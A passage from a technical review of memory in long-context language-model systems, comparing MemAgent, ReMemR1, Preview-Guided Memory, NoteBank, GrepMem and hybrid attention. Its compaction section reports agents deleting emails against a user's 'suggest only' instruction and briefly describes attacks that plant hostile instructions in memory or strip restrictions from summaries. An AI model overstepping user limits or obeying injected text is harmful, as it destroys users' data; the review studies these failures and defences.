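MemAgent's score stays flat, as it did on RULER-HQA. It does worse than the original model on the shorter texts, which suggests taking notes loses information the model could have used directly. It does better on the longest texts, though that group has only 108 questions. On tasks that require learning from examples in the text, MemAgent scored 17.3% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 33.3%. This fits the earlier finding that MemAgent discards labelled examples when it is given the item to label before it reads them.

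A more direct way to measure the loss is to give the same reader only the chunks that contain the evidence. *Preview-Guided Memory* did this with its own reader on HotpotQA. Accuracy was 87.5% for texts of 112,000 tokens and 85.9% for 224,000, compared with 80.5% and 75.8% when the reader read every chunk. Reading the irrelevant chunks therefore lowered accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points. Even with only the evidence chunks, the reader got 12 to 14% of the questions wrong.

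Some of those remaining errors occur when the reader writes the final answer, after it has finished updating the memory. For the version of the reader that chooses its own chunks, the researchers attributed 63 errors to a particular stage: 8 to skipping a chunk that mattered, 22 to updating the memory, and 33 to writing the final answer.

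## False, outdated and missing entries in the memory

A false entry in a memory can do more harm than a missing one, because the model treats it as fact in later steps and no longer has the text that would disprove it. Repeated rewriting also makes statements sound more or less certain than they originally did, drops instructions, and can leave an old value beside the new one. People can catch some of these errors by reading a memory written as text, but they can't see what it leaves out. Whether a model declines to answer when it lacks the facts depends on the model and the required answer format.

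### An early conclusion that outlived the evidence

One of MemAgent's test questions is how many inhabitants there are in the "country" where Brown State Fishing Lake is. The expected answer is 9,984, the population of Brown County, Kansas. At the start of the text, the model wrote in its memory that the lake was in Brown County, but also that the population of the United States was needed. At chunk 617 it added the figure 327,167,434 and recorded it as the answer. At chunk 728 it read the county's population and added that too, but it left its conclusion unchanged and got the question wrong.

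Yu and colleagues call this primacy bias, meaning that an early impression outweighs later evidence. The question said "country" where its writer presumably meant "county", which partly explains the error. A larger memory would not have helped, because the last note contained both the expected number and the wrong conclusion. The model had recorded its literal reading of "country" as settled and did not revisit it when the county's figure appeared.

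Similarly, in the Tata Consultancy run, the model attached a stray entry about Faridabad to Tata and, 116 chunks later, cited its own note as evidence for the connection.

### A wrong memory compared with an empty one

In *Reclaim Evaluation*, Kwon (2026) tested whether a wrong memory is worse than none. In a typical problem, someone buys 7 notebooks at \$4 and 9 pens at \$2, which comes to \$46. A planted remark gives the pens subtotal as \$27 instead of \$18, so the model arrives at \$55. In a new session, the model has only a short note from the first session and a message that the pens subtotal is wrong.

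With an empty note, Llama-3.1-8B and Grok 4.3 declined to answer in all 96 runs. With a note that kept only the wrong total, Llama gave a wrong answer in 17% of runs and Grok in 57%, and every wrong answer from Grok was that total. Neither note contained enough to work out the right answer. Kwon acknowledges that declining is almost automatic when there is no number to repeat, so the experiment mainly measures how readily a model repeats a number after being told that part of the calculation was wrong.

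When a note of similar length kept the prices and quantities but not the total, both models recovered the right answer in at least 99% of runs. Padding the wrong total with filler did not help at all. When a weak model wrote such a note itself from a one-line instruction, the recovery rate was 49% to 88%.

Storing the facts behind a conclusion therefore seems better than storing the conclusion alone, at least when those facts are few. This is easy for a shopping list but much harder for a conclusion that rests on passages scattered through 300 pages.

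### What repeated rewriting changes

A single round of summarising mostly loses facts and rarely invents them. In *Analyzing Repetition and Interference Effects in Memory-Constrained User Simulators*, Leong, Tomlin and Linzen (2026) had 27 models answer questions about short passages from very small memories, such as a 60-word summary or four stored entries. Except for the smallest, the models rarely chose false statements but often failed to choose true ones. People who heard the same passages chose at least one false statement in 28.7% of their answers.

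Those models had the whole passage in view when they wrote their notes, but in later rounds a model works from its own earlier wording. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) found that distortions in how certain a statement sounds accumulate over five successive rewrites. How fast they accumulate depends on the model. The share of texts that still matched the original in certainty fell steadily for a Claude 4.5 model but stayed about the same for GPT-5.4-nano.

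Distortion can also come from combining facts. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, examined 400 entries that two systems had written from long conversations, and found that 17 to 21% lacked support in the earlier conversation. Typical errors are adding a cause, changing when something happened, and recording a plan as something that already happened. For example, a user may mention a move to Boston and a new job, and the memory then states that the user moved because of the job, which is hard to spot as an error because the move and the job are both real.

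A memory can also lose facts when the model that maintains it is replaced. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) tested ten memory systems over 50 to 200 sessions and found this loss in memory that the model rewrites. Systems that store separate items and search them were hardly affected, presumably because the new model did not have to rewrite the existing items.

### Instructions that disappear

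An agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools, can fill its context window during a long job. A common solution is to compact the history into a summary, as Anthropic's service did with the list of web addresses. The summary is much like a fixed-size text memory that the agent updates only occasionally. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which the summary's length changed little when the history grew from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens.

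An agent running gpt-oss-120b was told to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until instructed. It deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions before compaction. Afterwards, when it received a message such as "continue", it deleted emails in 30 of them. Only 25 of the 100 summaries produced by compaction kept the restriction. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions and in 28 of the other 75.

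Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions, but only to 13. One reason may be that a summary can also misstate the task. In one session, the summary changed a request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional emails and spam.

The experiment follows an incident that Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta AI, described on X in February 2026. She had told her agent, OpenClaw, to confirm before acting, and it started deleting her inbox anyway. The experiment shows that compaction can cause this kind of failure, but not that compaction caused it in her case.

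In a larger set of tests with histories of about 100,000 tokens, the compaction methods kept 17% of such restrictions on average. GPT-5.4-mini, tested on longer histories, kept between 6.7% and 98% depending on the kind of conversation. Restrictions survived more often when they came late in the history or when the user called them important, but neither guaranteed that they would survive.

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), about one of three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. The first compaction thus removed about a third of the rules, while each later one removed, on average, only about 7% of those remaining. MemAgent's facts were likewise most at risk when the model first had to record them. In real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times as often as descriptions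 of what to build.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that rewriting causes these losses, rather than shortening itself. The results from Wang and colleagues don't fit that explanation very well. One of their methods kept only the last five turns and another deleted individual words, and both lost almost every restriction the researchers had placed at the start. Any method that doesn't single out instructions seems likely to lose them.

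In their solution, a small model reads each message from the user and adds any restriction to a separate list, which the system attaches to the summary. The list contained 90 to 95% of the restrictions. On test questions with two possible answers, the agent's model chose the permitted one 93 to 96% of the time, up from about 54%. The list grows with every new instruction, so it isn't strictly a fixed-size memory, but users usually write far less than an agent reads.

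Hostile text can enter a memory like any other text. An agent may copy an instruction from a web page into its summary and follow it long after the page has left its context. *Governance Decay* (2026) describes the opposite attack, in which someone causes the summary to omit a legitimate restriction. Both attacks are easier when a memory doesn't record who said what. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports tests in which memories kept a claim but dropped the limits its source had placed on its use. This happened in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each entry with its authority stopped the resulting unauthorised actions.

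### Facts that change

When a fact changes, the model has to replace the old value in its memory and leave unrelated entries alone. Sometimes it must also change entries that depend on that fact. If a user moves to another city, the stored route to work is probably wrong, even if nobody mentions the route. *MEME*, by Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues, tests whether systems update dependent facts and whether they recognise that an answer has become uncertain.

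Keeping both the old and current versions of a fact is risky. Turowski (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave models four statements, including the current version of the fact being asked about. Qwen2.5-7B answered every question correctly when the other three statements were unrelated, but only 44.6% when one of them was an outdated version. Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell to 87.8%. Across both models, all 50 answers that became wrong gave an outdated value. The statements came from a searchable store, but a note with both versions poses the same problem.

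Deleting or marking old values helps. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that memory stores which only added entries did worse than no memory once facts had reversed, while stores that withdrew contradicted entries stayed accurate. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) uses 234 scenarios with changing facts and attributes its method's gains mainly to marking replaced values and prompting the model to work out the current state again.

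However, a memory that keeps only current values can't be used to answer questions about earlier ones. It needs to hold two values to show what a budget was before the last change, and a counter to show how often the budget changed. Keeping the full order of changes takes space that grows with their number. But fixed memory is only part of the difficulty. Zhu and colleagues found that answers about previous values and numbers of changes got much worse as updates accumulated, even when the model had the full history in its input.

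### StateBench

*StateBench*, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in November 2026, tests how well models keep track of things that change over a long text. Ai2 gives the example of a mystery novel in which John hands Mary a knife just before a murder. The benchmark itself uses variables whose starting values are given and then change between 8 and 64,000 times. The model has to give the final values, either directly or by choosing one of five candidates.

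A model needs to carry forward only 27 bits to track four variables with values below 100, however many times they change. If each new value replaces the old one, the model needs only the last value assigned to each variable. Swaps between variables are harder to track because missing one can make the final answer wrong.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), the accompanying paper, reports on models with 275 million parameters trained directly on the task with up to 256 changes. Of the architectures tested, only pure Gated DeltaNet has a fixed-size memory.

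| Kind of change | Example | Gated DeltaNet | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set once | x = 4 | Correct at all lengths | Fails on longer texts |
| Replaced | x = 4, later x = 2 | Correct at all lengths | Fails on longer texts |
| Changed relative to itself | x = x + 5 | Correct at all lengths | Fails on longer texts |
| Swapped | x and y trade values | Learned, but fails on longer texts | Not fully learned |

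The better transformers stayed accurate up to roughly ten times the training length. On swaps, Gated DeltaNet did so too, but only when $\beta$ could exceed 1, which lets the model reverse the sign of what it has stored. With $\beta$ limited to 1, it began to fail as soon as texts were longer than those in training. Hybrid models behaved much like Gated DeltaNet, although they also keep a growing cache.

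A fixed memory is therefore an advantage here, at least after training on the task. The recurrent model updates the current values at each step, while a transformer has to compute them from the whole list of changes.

Ordinary training on text doesn't produce the same skill. On texts longer than 64,000 tokens, a pretrained Gated DeltaNet of the same size correctly answered only about half the questions about replaced values, where guessing would give 20%. On swaps, every pretrained model of this kind, including two with 7 billion parameters, did no better than chance. These scores are generous because they come from the best of six ways of writing out each problem.

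The benchmark also covered Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna. They did well on values that were set once or replaced, but their accuracy on the two harder kinds of change fell to chance at lengths between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Because these models could access the whole text, their results reflect the difficulty of the task rather than information lost from a fixed-size memory.

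### Checking what a memory contains

A person can check a written note against the original text, if that text still exists, and citations make this quicker. But incomplete citations can make a true entry look false. When Liu and Zhao searched more of the earlier conversation, they found support for about 60% of the entries whose citations were insufficient.

Automatic checks removed few of the false entries. The audit covered 313 supported entries and 78 unsupported ones. Given only the citations, Qwen3-30B-A3B accepted 90.4% of the supported entries and 84.6% of the unsupported ones. When it was given more of the conversation and checked each claim and relation separately, it accepted 90.7% and 76.9%, respectively. The drop in accepted unsupported entries could be due to chance ($p = 0.24$). Language models also produced the reference labels, so the exact rates are uncertain.

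A reader also can't tell from a note what is missing. Nothing in MemAgent's final note on Tata showed that an earlier note had mentioned Mumbai. A system can at least record when it has cut a list short. Kwon found that notes which kept the inputs to a calculation failed without warning once the list of inputs no longer fitted, unless a line in the note stated whether the list was complete.

To check what a matrix memory holds, a developer can only ask the model questions or train a second network to reconstruct text from the state, as Badger did with a single vector. A failed reconstruction doesn't prove that the information is gone. A false entry is also harder to remove from a matrix than from a note, where anyone can delete the line, because each number in the matrix may contain contributions from many items.

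### Whether models notice that they have forgotten

Some models treat a fact missing from their memory as false. In the experiment by Leong and colleagues, models sometimes chose "None of the above" when one of the listed statements was true.

Kwon's arithmetic test shows how much the answer format affects whether a model declines to answer. The note again contained only the outdated total. In one version the model answered in ordinary text, and in the other it had to fill in a number and could not decline.

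| Model | Wrong answer in ordinary text | Old total when a number is required |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 49% |
| Grok 4.3 | 57% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 85% |

Four of these models, including the small GPT-4o mini, never gave a wrong answer in ordinary text, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. When they had to provide a number, they mostly repeated the old one. A model with an empty note would also have to make up a number, so the second column doesn't show that the outdated note caused more errors. The outdated note did make the errors consistent and plausible, which could make them harder for a later step to catch. Sonnet repeated the old total in every run with the outdated note, but refused to invent a number in half the runs with an empty one.

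The same pattern appeared on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which a wrong answer can lead to a wrong action. When the agent could pass the case to a person, the strongest models took a harmful action in at most 7% of cases, while GPT-4o mini and the open models did so in 78 to 96%. Without that option, three of the four strongest models also took the wrong action, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused.

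## Going back to the source text

A model can recover a fact lost from its memory if the system has kept the text, or a record of it, elsewhere. Several systems now combine a small working memory with a larger store from which they fetch passages. Each step stays within a fixed window, but total storage grows with the length of the text. Fetching passages has so far raised accuracy by only a few percentage points for models that have the question while they read. The gains can be far larger when someone asks for exact details after the model has read the text.

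### What a store adds

If $D$ is the store and $r$ is a request for something in it, the update becomes

$$m_k = U\big(m_{k-1},\, c_k,\, q,\, F(D, r)\big),$$

where $F$ returns a passage of limited length. The window has to be slightly larger to fit that passage, but its size doesn't depend on the length of the text. The model's computation therefore remains linear if the number of requests per chunk is limited.

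Plain text takes up very little space compared with the key-value cache, whose growth was one reason to avoid full attention. The 3.5 million tokens of MemAgent's longest test take up about 15 megabytes as text and about 200 gigabytes as a key-value cache in Qwen2.5-7B.

The capacity limits on a fixed memory don't apply to a system that stores the source text and can retrieve parts of it. Its working memory only has to contain enough for the model to detect that a fact is missing and retrieve it.

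### ReMemR1: searching old notes

*Look Back to Reason Forward* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces ReMemR1, which works like MemAgent but keeps every note it writes. After each chunk, the model writes a new note and a short query. A program then finds the earlier note that contains the largest share of the query's words and gives it to the model with the next chunk. The search runs at every step, so the model decides what to search for but not whether to search.

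ReMemR1 can't recover a fact that the model never wrote in a note. In the three MemAgent failures traced earlier, the model had mentioned the relevant people or facts in some note, so a search with the right query might have helped. Shi and colleagues describe another failure, in which MemAgent never noted a fact it needed. The question was whether the director of *Is There Justice?* or the director of *The Barrier of Flames* died first. The first chunk gave the dates of Stuart Paton, a British director who died in 1944, and MemAgent wrote nothing about him. Two chunks later it read that Paton had directed *Is There Justice?*, but none of its notes contained his date of death. It then based its answer on an unrelated entry about another filmmaker, and the answer was wrong.

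ReMemR1 answered the same question correctly because it wrote down Paton's dates in its first note and kept them in every later one. The old notes it retrieved, as far as the paper prints them, contained nothing more about him, so the example is a weak demonstration of its search.

The paper also describes two of ReMemR1's failures. In one, the model kept searching for the president of the United States, an example from its instructions, although the question was about a Spanish political party. In the other, it wrote in its first note that the maker of the Holden Commodore also made the Ford Falcon and the Toyota Supra. It later read the correct information and added it to its notes, but still gave the false answer. Searching old notes can't correct an error like this, because the error is in the notes.

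In the team's tests with 7B models, ReMemR1 scored higher than MemAgent on HotpotQA questions at every length. Its lead was 0.5 points with 50 articles and 5.0 points with 6,400 articles, where ReMemR1 scored 80.8%. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a similar set of questions that neither system had trained on, ReMemR1 scored 50.3% with 6,400 articles and MemAgent scored 44.7%.

Some of this improvement comes from extra rewards in training. ReMemR1 gets them when a note gains words from the correct answer, or when a fetched note supplies answer words that were missing from both the current note and the chunk. With 3B models and 6,400 articles, MemAgent scored 58.8%. ReMemR1 scored 63.3% when its training rewarded only the final answer, and 66.1% with the extra rewards. The extra rewards don't cover the facts that link one step to the next. In the question about the two directors, the answer is a film title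 that already appears in the question, so writing down Paton's date of death earns no extra reward.

The model also has to learn what to search for. ReMemR1 averaged 67.8% accuracy on HotpotQA over eight input lengths when it wrote its own queries. When it used the original question as the query at every step, its average fell to 61.5%, below MemAgent's 63.6%.

With 6,400 articles, searching took 1.7 seconds in total, but the time per question rose by 36%, from 1,422 to 1,936 seconds. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the increase to writing the queries. They call the extra computation negligible, but that is true only of the search itself.

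### InfMem and MemReread: returning to the document

InfMem and MemReread, two other systems from 2026, go back to the document instead of to old notes. InfMem retrieves passages from it, and MemReread rereads it using its current memory as a guide. Both can find a fact that the model read but did not write down.

Methods that reread the source text still depend on the memory to show what is missing. In the earlier example about Brown State Fishing Lake, MemAgent had recorded the population of the United States as the answer. A model with that note has no obvious reason to search again, even if the whole text is available. Rereading also takes a lot of computation when the model can't locate the part of the text it needs.

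### Preview-Guided Memory: skimming before reading

*Preview-Guided Memory* (PGM) goes through the text twice. In the first pass, the model writes a preview of each chunk, a short list of its topics, without seeing the question. It can preview all chunks in parallel, since no preview depends on another. A trained selector then receives the question and one page of previews at a time, and chooses which chunks to read in detail. The model reads those chunks in their original order and keeps a note of up to 1,024 tokens. At each update it also sees the previews of neighbouring chunks, and it can leave the note unchanged.

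The system stores the source text and the previews. It chooses all the chunks before the second pass, so the model can't go back to a skipped chunk, whatever it finds during that pass. If a preview leaves out the detail that makes a chunk relevant, the selector may miss the chunk. The system also can't recover a fact that the model read in the second pass but left out of its note.

Previews help with facts whose importance becomes clear only later. In the coin-flip example behind the random-access bound, a preview that gives the position in advance reduces the memory needed to one bit. Real previews are less specific. In the Hunter Davies case, the previews at chunk 16 listed the film that was coming up, but not its author or his birth date. Under its instructions, the model may use previews only as a guide, so any fact in the note has to come from the old note or the current chunk.

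The researchers first trained the selector on labels showing which chunks contained evidence, then used reinforcement learning based on the final answers. The selector got a bonus for skipping text only when the answer was correct. At 112,000 tokens, it chose 46% of the text, and the system answered 81.3% of the questions correctly. With about the same amount of text chosen at random, the system answered 43.9% correctly.

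The first pass makes it hard for PGM to save computation on a single question. Let $s$ be the number of tokens processed to write one preview, $u$ the number for one update in the second pass, $m$ the number for one MemAgent update, and $\rho$ the share of chunks selected. Leaving out the selector, which adds a little more, PGM's cost relative to MemAgent's is about

$$\frac{s}{m} + \rho\,\frac{u}{m}.$$

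To write a preview, PGM reads all 5,000 tokens of a chunk, while a MemAgent step handles at most 8,272 tokens. The previews therefore take at least 60% as many tokens as a full MemAgent run, so PGM can use fewer tokens overall only if its second pass takes less than 40% of that run's tokens. But the previews don't depend on the question, so the system can reuse them. With ten questions about the same document, PGM used 7 to 27% fewer tokens per question than MemAgent.

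### A comparison on the same questions

*Preview-Guided Memory* compares these systems on RULER-HQA, using the same 128 questions at each of five lengths. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the shortest and longest lengths and the average over all five. The last column gives the tokens each system processed relative to MemAgent. InfMem and MemReread used 4B models, and the others used 7B models.

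| System | 28,000 | 896,000 | Average | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemAgent | 79.7 | 75.0 | 75.8 | 1.00 |
| ReMemR1 | 82.0 | 71.9 | 76.7 | 1.38 |
| PGM, selected chunks | 82.8 | 75.0 | 78.8 | 1.29 |
| PGM, all chunks | 82.0 | 68.8 | 75.0 | 2.31 |
| InfMem | 68.8 | 69.5 | 68.4 | 0.44 |
| MemReread | 57.0 | 38.3 | 44.7 | 2.98 |

PGM has the highest average, but it uses 29% more tokens than MemAgent to get 19 more answers right out of 640. The 640 answers come from the same 128 questions repeated at five lengths, so the lead could easily be smaller on other questions. PGM's developers ran the comparison themselves.

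ReMemR1's advantage is even less certain. In its own paper it led MemAgent by 5 points at the longest length, but here it trails by 3. With 128 questions, neither difference is large enough to show which system is better on very long texts.

InfMem's average was lower, but its accuracy was practically the same at 28,000 and 896,000 tokens, and it processed less than half as many tokens as MemAgent. InfMem also used a smaller model, so we would need a comparison with models of the same size to tell whether its method or its model size explains the lower scores.

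PGM's final notes preserved 85.6% of the supporting facts when it read only the selected chunks, about the same as when it read everything. But they contained slightly less irrelevant text, which may have made them easier to use.

Previews seem to help a little. When the researchers removed them from the second pass but kept the same selected chunks, accuracy fell from 78.8% to 76.1%. But the model had been trained with previews, so the drop may be due to the unfamiliar input. A separate model trained to read all chunks without previews scored 73.9%, 1.1 points below PGM reading all chunks with them.

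Fetching more text would probably not help PGM much on these questions. The selected chunks contained all the supporting evidence for 94 to 98% of the questions, depending on length. The error audit mentioned earlier covered 135 wrong answers. The researchers could trace 63 of them to a cause, and only 8 of those came from selecting chunks.

PGM scored 34.8% on the harder and more varied questions of LongBench v2, compared with 29.0% for MemAgent and 26.0% for ReMemR1. It scored 34.6% when it read every chunk, so selecting chunks accounts for almost none of that improvement.

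### Does MemAgent beat retrieval?

*Retrieval* is the usual way for a model to use a long document without reading all of it. A program splits the text into passages, ranks them by how well they match the question, and gives the best ones to the model. It can match words, as the standard method BM25 does, or compare embeddings, which are vectors that a neural network computes to represent the meaning of a passage.

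Yu and colleagues overstate MemAgent-14B's lead over retrieval on LongBench questions because their table divides the retrieval systems' totals for five datasets by six. They report that MemAgent-14B clearly beats retrieval, with an average of 51.0% against 39.4% for the best 14B retrieval system. Dividing by five raises that system's average to 47.3% and reduces MemAgent's lead from 11.6 points to 3.7.

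Newer tests in *Preview-Guided Memory* show that the result depends heavily on how much text the system retrieves and how the model uses it. The results below are from RULER-HQA, again with MemAgent's token use set to 1.

| System | 28,000 | 896,000 | Average | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching, single prompt | 46.1 | 0.8 | 23.0 | 0.02 |
| Embeddings, single prompt | 53.9 | 3.9 | 31.1 | 0.03 |
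| Word matching, PGM's reader | 79.7 | 72.7 | 72.7 | 1.21 |
| Embeddings, PGM's reader | 69.5 | 51.6 | 57.7 | 1.21 |
| MemAgent | 79.7 | 75.0 | 75.8 | 1.00 |

The first two systems put the best passages back in their original order and give them to the model in one prompt. They process about a fortieth as many tokens as MemAgent, but their accuracy on the longest texts is close to zero.

The next two systems use PGM's trained reader and previews, and they select about as much text as PGM's selector does, which is nearly half of the input at the lengths where the paper gives figures. The system that selects by word matching scores within about three points of MemAgent. Without previews, it scores 69.8%. So MemAgent beats retrieval on this test, but the lead is small when the retrieval system has a reader trained for the task and can read a large share of the text. The results don't show how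 well that reader would do with only a few passages, which would be a more useful comparison for anyone trying to save computation.

Multi-hop questions are hard for this kind of retrieval because it searches only once, using the words of the question. The question about *Here We Go Round the Mulberry Bush* shares many words with the nursery rhyme of the same name, but may share almost none with the biography of Hunter Davies. Once the model had read that Davies wrote the novel, a second search using his name would easily find his biography.

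On LongBench v2, MemAgent did little better than guessing, and single-prompt retrieval did about the same. Retrieval scored 28.2% with word matching, slightly below MemAgent, and 30.0% with embeddings, slightly above it.

### NoteBank: replaying text through a recurrent model

The systems described so far use written notes and receive the question before they decide what to keep. NoteBank, from October 2026, adds a text store to models with a fixed vector memory and selects what to store before any question arrives. Schmidhuber (2026) argues in *History Replays Itself* that the recurrent state doesn't need to do all the long-term storage.

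While the model reads, NoteBank archives some of the text and uses the model's internal features as addresses. Later it uses similar features to find the relevant passages and runs them through the model again as if they were new text, so the state has to hold the evidence only over a short stretch of text. The method needs no further training or separate search model.

On six of RULER's retrieval tasks at one million tokens, NoteBank raised the average accuracy of Gated DeltaNet from 1.7% to 70.3%. Schmidhuber found no significant decline in accuracy between 4,000 and one million tokens. The model could evidently use the planted facts when they were recent, so without NoteBank it failed mostly because it could not keep them or find them in its state. The method also improved results on both versions of LongBench and worked with larger models, including Mamba-2-8B and Qwen3.5-9B.

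NoteBank can't recover text that it never archived. This risk is greater than it would be with a complete copy of the document, because NoteBank has to select what to archive without access to the question. Some of the remaining errors may come from missing text, and others from fetching the wrong passage or misreading the right one.

NoteBank's stored context takes about 1/2,600 of the space of a full key-value cache in a transformer of the same width and depth. For a million tokens, a typical 1.3-billion-parameter transformer with 24 layers and vectors of 2,048 entries would need roughly 200 gigabytes for that cache, while NoteBank's store would need about 75 megabytes. Many current transformers share keys and values among attention heads and have much smaller caches, so the saving is smaller for them. NoteBank adds at most 0.025% more arithmetic.

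A similar method works with ordinary transformers. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) presents a system that indexes earlier text by its unusual words, those that a running model of the document predicts poorly. For each word, it keeps the last 16 occurrences and the sentences around them. Without changing the models' weights, the system found a seven-digit code in 99 or 100 of 100 trials at lengths from 32,000 to one million tokens.

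That test suits the index very well, because a random code is about as unpredictable as text can be. Across all 13 RULER tasks, the system scored 70.8% with Llama-3.1-8B at 128,000 tokens, about the same as full attention's 69.9%. With Mistral-7B at 32,000 tokens, it scored 67.8%, well below full attention's 75.5%. The index may never include a fact expressed entirely in common words, and it keeps at most the 16 most recent mentions of a name.

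### GrepMem: searching a complete history

GrepMem stores everything, so it doesn't have to select what to keep. Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026), in *Forget Freely, Grep Later*, built it for agents whose work outgrows their context window. The agent compacts its history into a summary as usual, but a program also adds every message and tool result to a plain-text log. After the first compaction, the agent can search this log with regular expressions (patterns that match text). The search tool returns the matching lines with some surrounding text, or just counts them.

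The agent decides when to search. Nothing disappears from the log, so the agent misses a fact only if it doesn't search for it or can't find a pattern that matches it. In principle, the order of the evidence also stops mattering. An agent could search for Sachin Warrier, read that he had worked for Tata Consultancy Services, and then search for the company's headquarters, whichever article came first.

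The researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-9B for each of several ways of managing context, all with a window of about 33,000 tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after training. In the first two tests, the model read a stream of 33,000 to 968,000 tokens before it received any questions. In the third, it researched three questions in one session, all given at the start. In the last, it read records of another agent's work and answered questions about them afterwards.

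| Method | Exact values | Service logs | Three questions | Agent records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 13.9 | 6.6 | 38.1 | 45.2 |
| Hiding old tool results | 20.7 | 6.6 | 34.8 | 44.9 |
| MemGPT-style memory | 99.9 | 50.0 | 39.9 | 45.4 |
| GrepMem | 97.4 | 95.3 | 46.9 | 46.1 |

The MemGPT-style system also has a searchable history, along with a notepad and an archive that the model manages itself. It matches GrepMem at finding exact values but does much worse on service logs, where some questions require counting the entries that meet a condition. GrepMem can count matching lines, which may explain much of the difference. Training also helped, since GrepMem scored 75.0% on the logs before training.

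These results are the clearest reason to keep the source text. The same model, with the same window, answers nearly every question when it has access to that text.

GrepMem's advantage on research questions is less convincing. It led summaries by 8.8 points after training, but before training summaries were ahead, at 45.2% against 40.9%. Training made the summarising agent worse, and it is unclear from the results why. The two methods' best scores differ by only 1.7 points, which could be due to chance with 828 questions.

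On the agent records, GrepMem scored 0.9 points higher than summaries but used 2.3 times as many tokens, with about 19 searches per record. Yang and colleagues point out that many of those questions are about causes or changes of state, which a summary can preserve. So even when the question comes at the end, the benefit of keeping the full text depends on whether the answer needs a detail that the summary left out.

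Token use was lower on the tests with exact values and service logs, where GrepMem used 19% more tokens than summaries alone but 29% as many as the MemGPT-style system. GrepMem needs no embeddings or index. However, it keeps the complete log, which may contain private information that a summary would have dropped.

The main weakness of keyword search is that it matches characters, not meaning. An agent looking for a customer's change of address might search for "address" or "moved" and miss a message that reads "we're in Leeds now".

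## Combining a fixed state with full or growing attention

A model can use a fixed-size state in most layers and full attention in the rest. This gives it exact access to earlier tokens with a fraction of the usual storage. Many large open models now work this way. Their storage still grows with the length of the text, and for very long texts their computation grows quadratically. Models without full-attention layers can slow or stop this growth, but in most tests they recall less from long texts.

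### How a hybrid model divides the work

Hybrid models commonly place one full-attention layer after every three fixed-state layers. The fixed-state layers do most of the processing and use the same amount of compute per token however long the text is. The full-attention layers keep a key and a value for every token, so they can still retrieve details that the states have lost. *Attention Editing* (2026) explains that only the full-attention layers need a cache that grows.

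Kimi Linear, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, also divides the handling of word order between its two kinds of layer (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, *Kimi Linear*, 2025). The full-attention layers get no explicit information about where tokens stand in the text, so they mainly match content. The fixed-state layers, where older content fades, have to keep track of order and distance.

To see what a hybrid saves, take Qwen2.5-7B, the 28-layer transformer behind the smaller MemAgent, and suppose 21 of its layers had a fixed-size state instead. Each remaining full-attention layer stores 2,048 bytes per token. If each fixed-state layer has 28 heads, each with a matrix of 128 by 128 numbers at 32 bits, the 21 states take about 38.5 million bytes together. Storage for $N$ tokens then changes from

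$$57{,}344\,N \quad\text{to}\quad 14{,}336\,N + 38{,}500{,}000 \text{ bytes.}$$

For the arithmetic, recall that passing one token through this model's weights costs as much as about 32,000 comparisons. A token has $N/2$ earlier tokens on average, and only a quarter of the hybrid's layers compare it with them, so the total changes from

$$N\left(32{,}000 + \frac{N}{2}\right) \quad\text{to}\quad N\left(32{,}000 + \frac{N}{8}\right).$$

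This leaves out the arithmetic on the states themselves, which is small.

| Length of text | Cache, full attention | Cache and states, hybrid | Hybrid's share of storage | Hybrid's share of arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 0.23 GB | 0.10 GB | 42% | 96% |
| 128,000 tokens | 7.3 GB | 1.9 GB | 26% | 50% |
| 1 million tokens | 57 GB | 14 GB | 25% | 30% |
| 10 million tokens | 573 GB | 143 GB | 25% | 25% |

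Neither share ever falls below a quarter. Going from one million tokens to two million multiplies the hybrid's arithmetic by 3.6, close to the factor of four that full attention approaches. On MemAgent's longest test, 3.5 million tokens, the hybrid would need a 50-gigabyte cache, which fits on one H100. It would also need about eight times as much arithmetic as MemAgent.

### Moonshot's comparison with full attention

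Zhang and colleagues chose the ratio of fixed-state to full-attention layers by training small 16-layer models. Perplexity on held-out text, where lower is better, was 5.77 with full attention alone. It was 5.66 with one fixed-state layer for each full-attention layer, 5.65 with three, 5.70 with seven and 5.82 with fifteen. Three to one was as good as one to one and needed less computation to run. But these models trained on texts of 4,096 tokens, so the test is weak evidence of how many full-attention layers a model needs to recall a detail from 100,000 tokens back.

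The main experiment compared three models with 48 billion parameters each, of which 3 billion are active for each token. All were trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. One used full attention throughout, one was a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet, and the third, Kimi Linear, used Kimi Delta Attention. The table shows scores at 128,000 tokens for five of the eight long-text tests in *Kimi Linear* and the average of all eight.

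| Test | Full attention | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULER | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
| MRCR (telling similar passages apart) | 22.6 | 23.9 | 29.6 |
| RepoQA (finding code) | 63.0 | 63.0 | 68.5 |
| FRAMES (multi-hop questions) | 60.5 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| LongBench v2 | 36.1 | 32.6 | 35.0 |
| Average of eight | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

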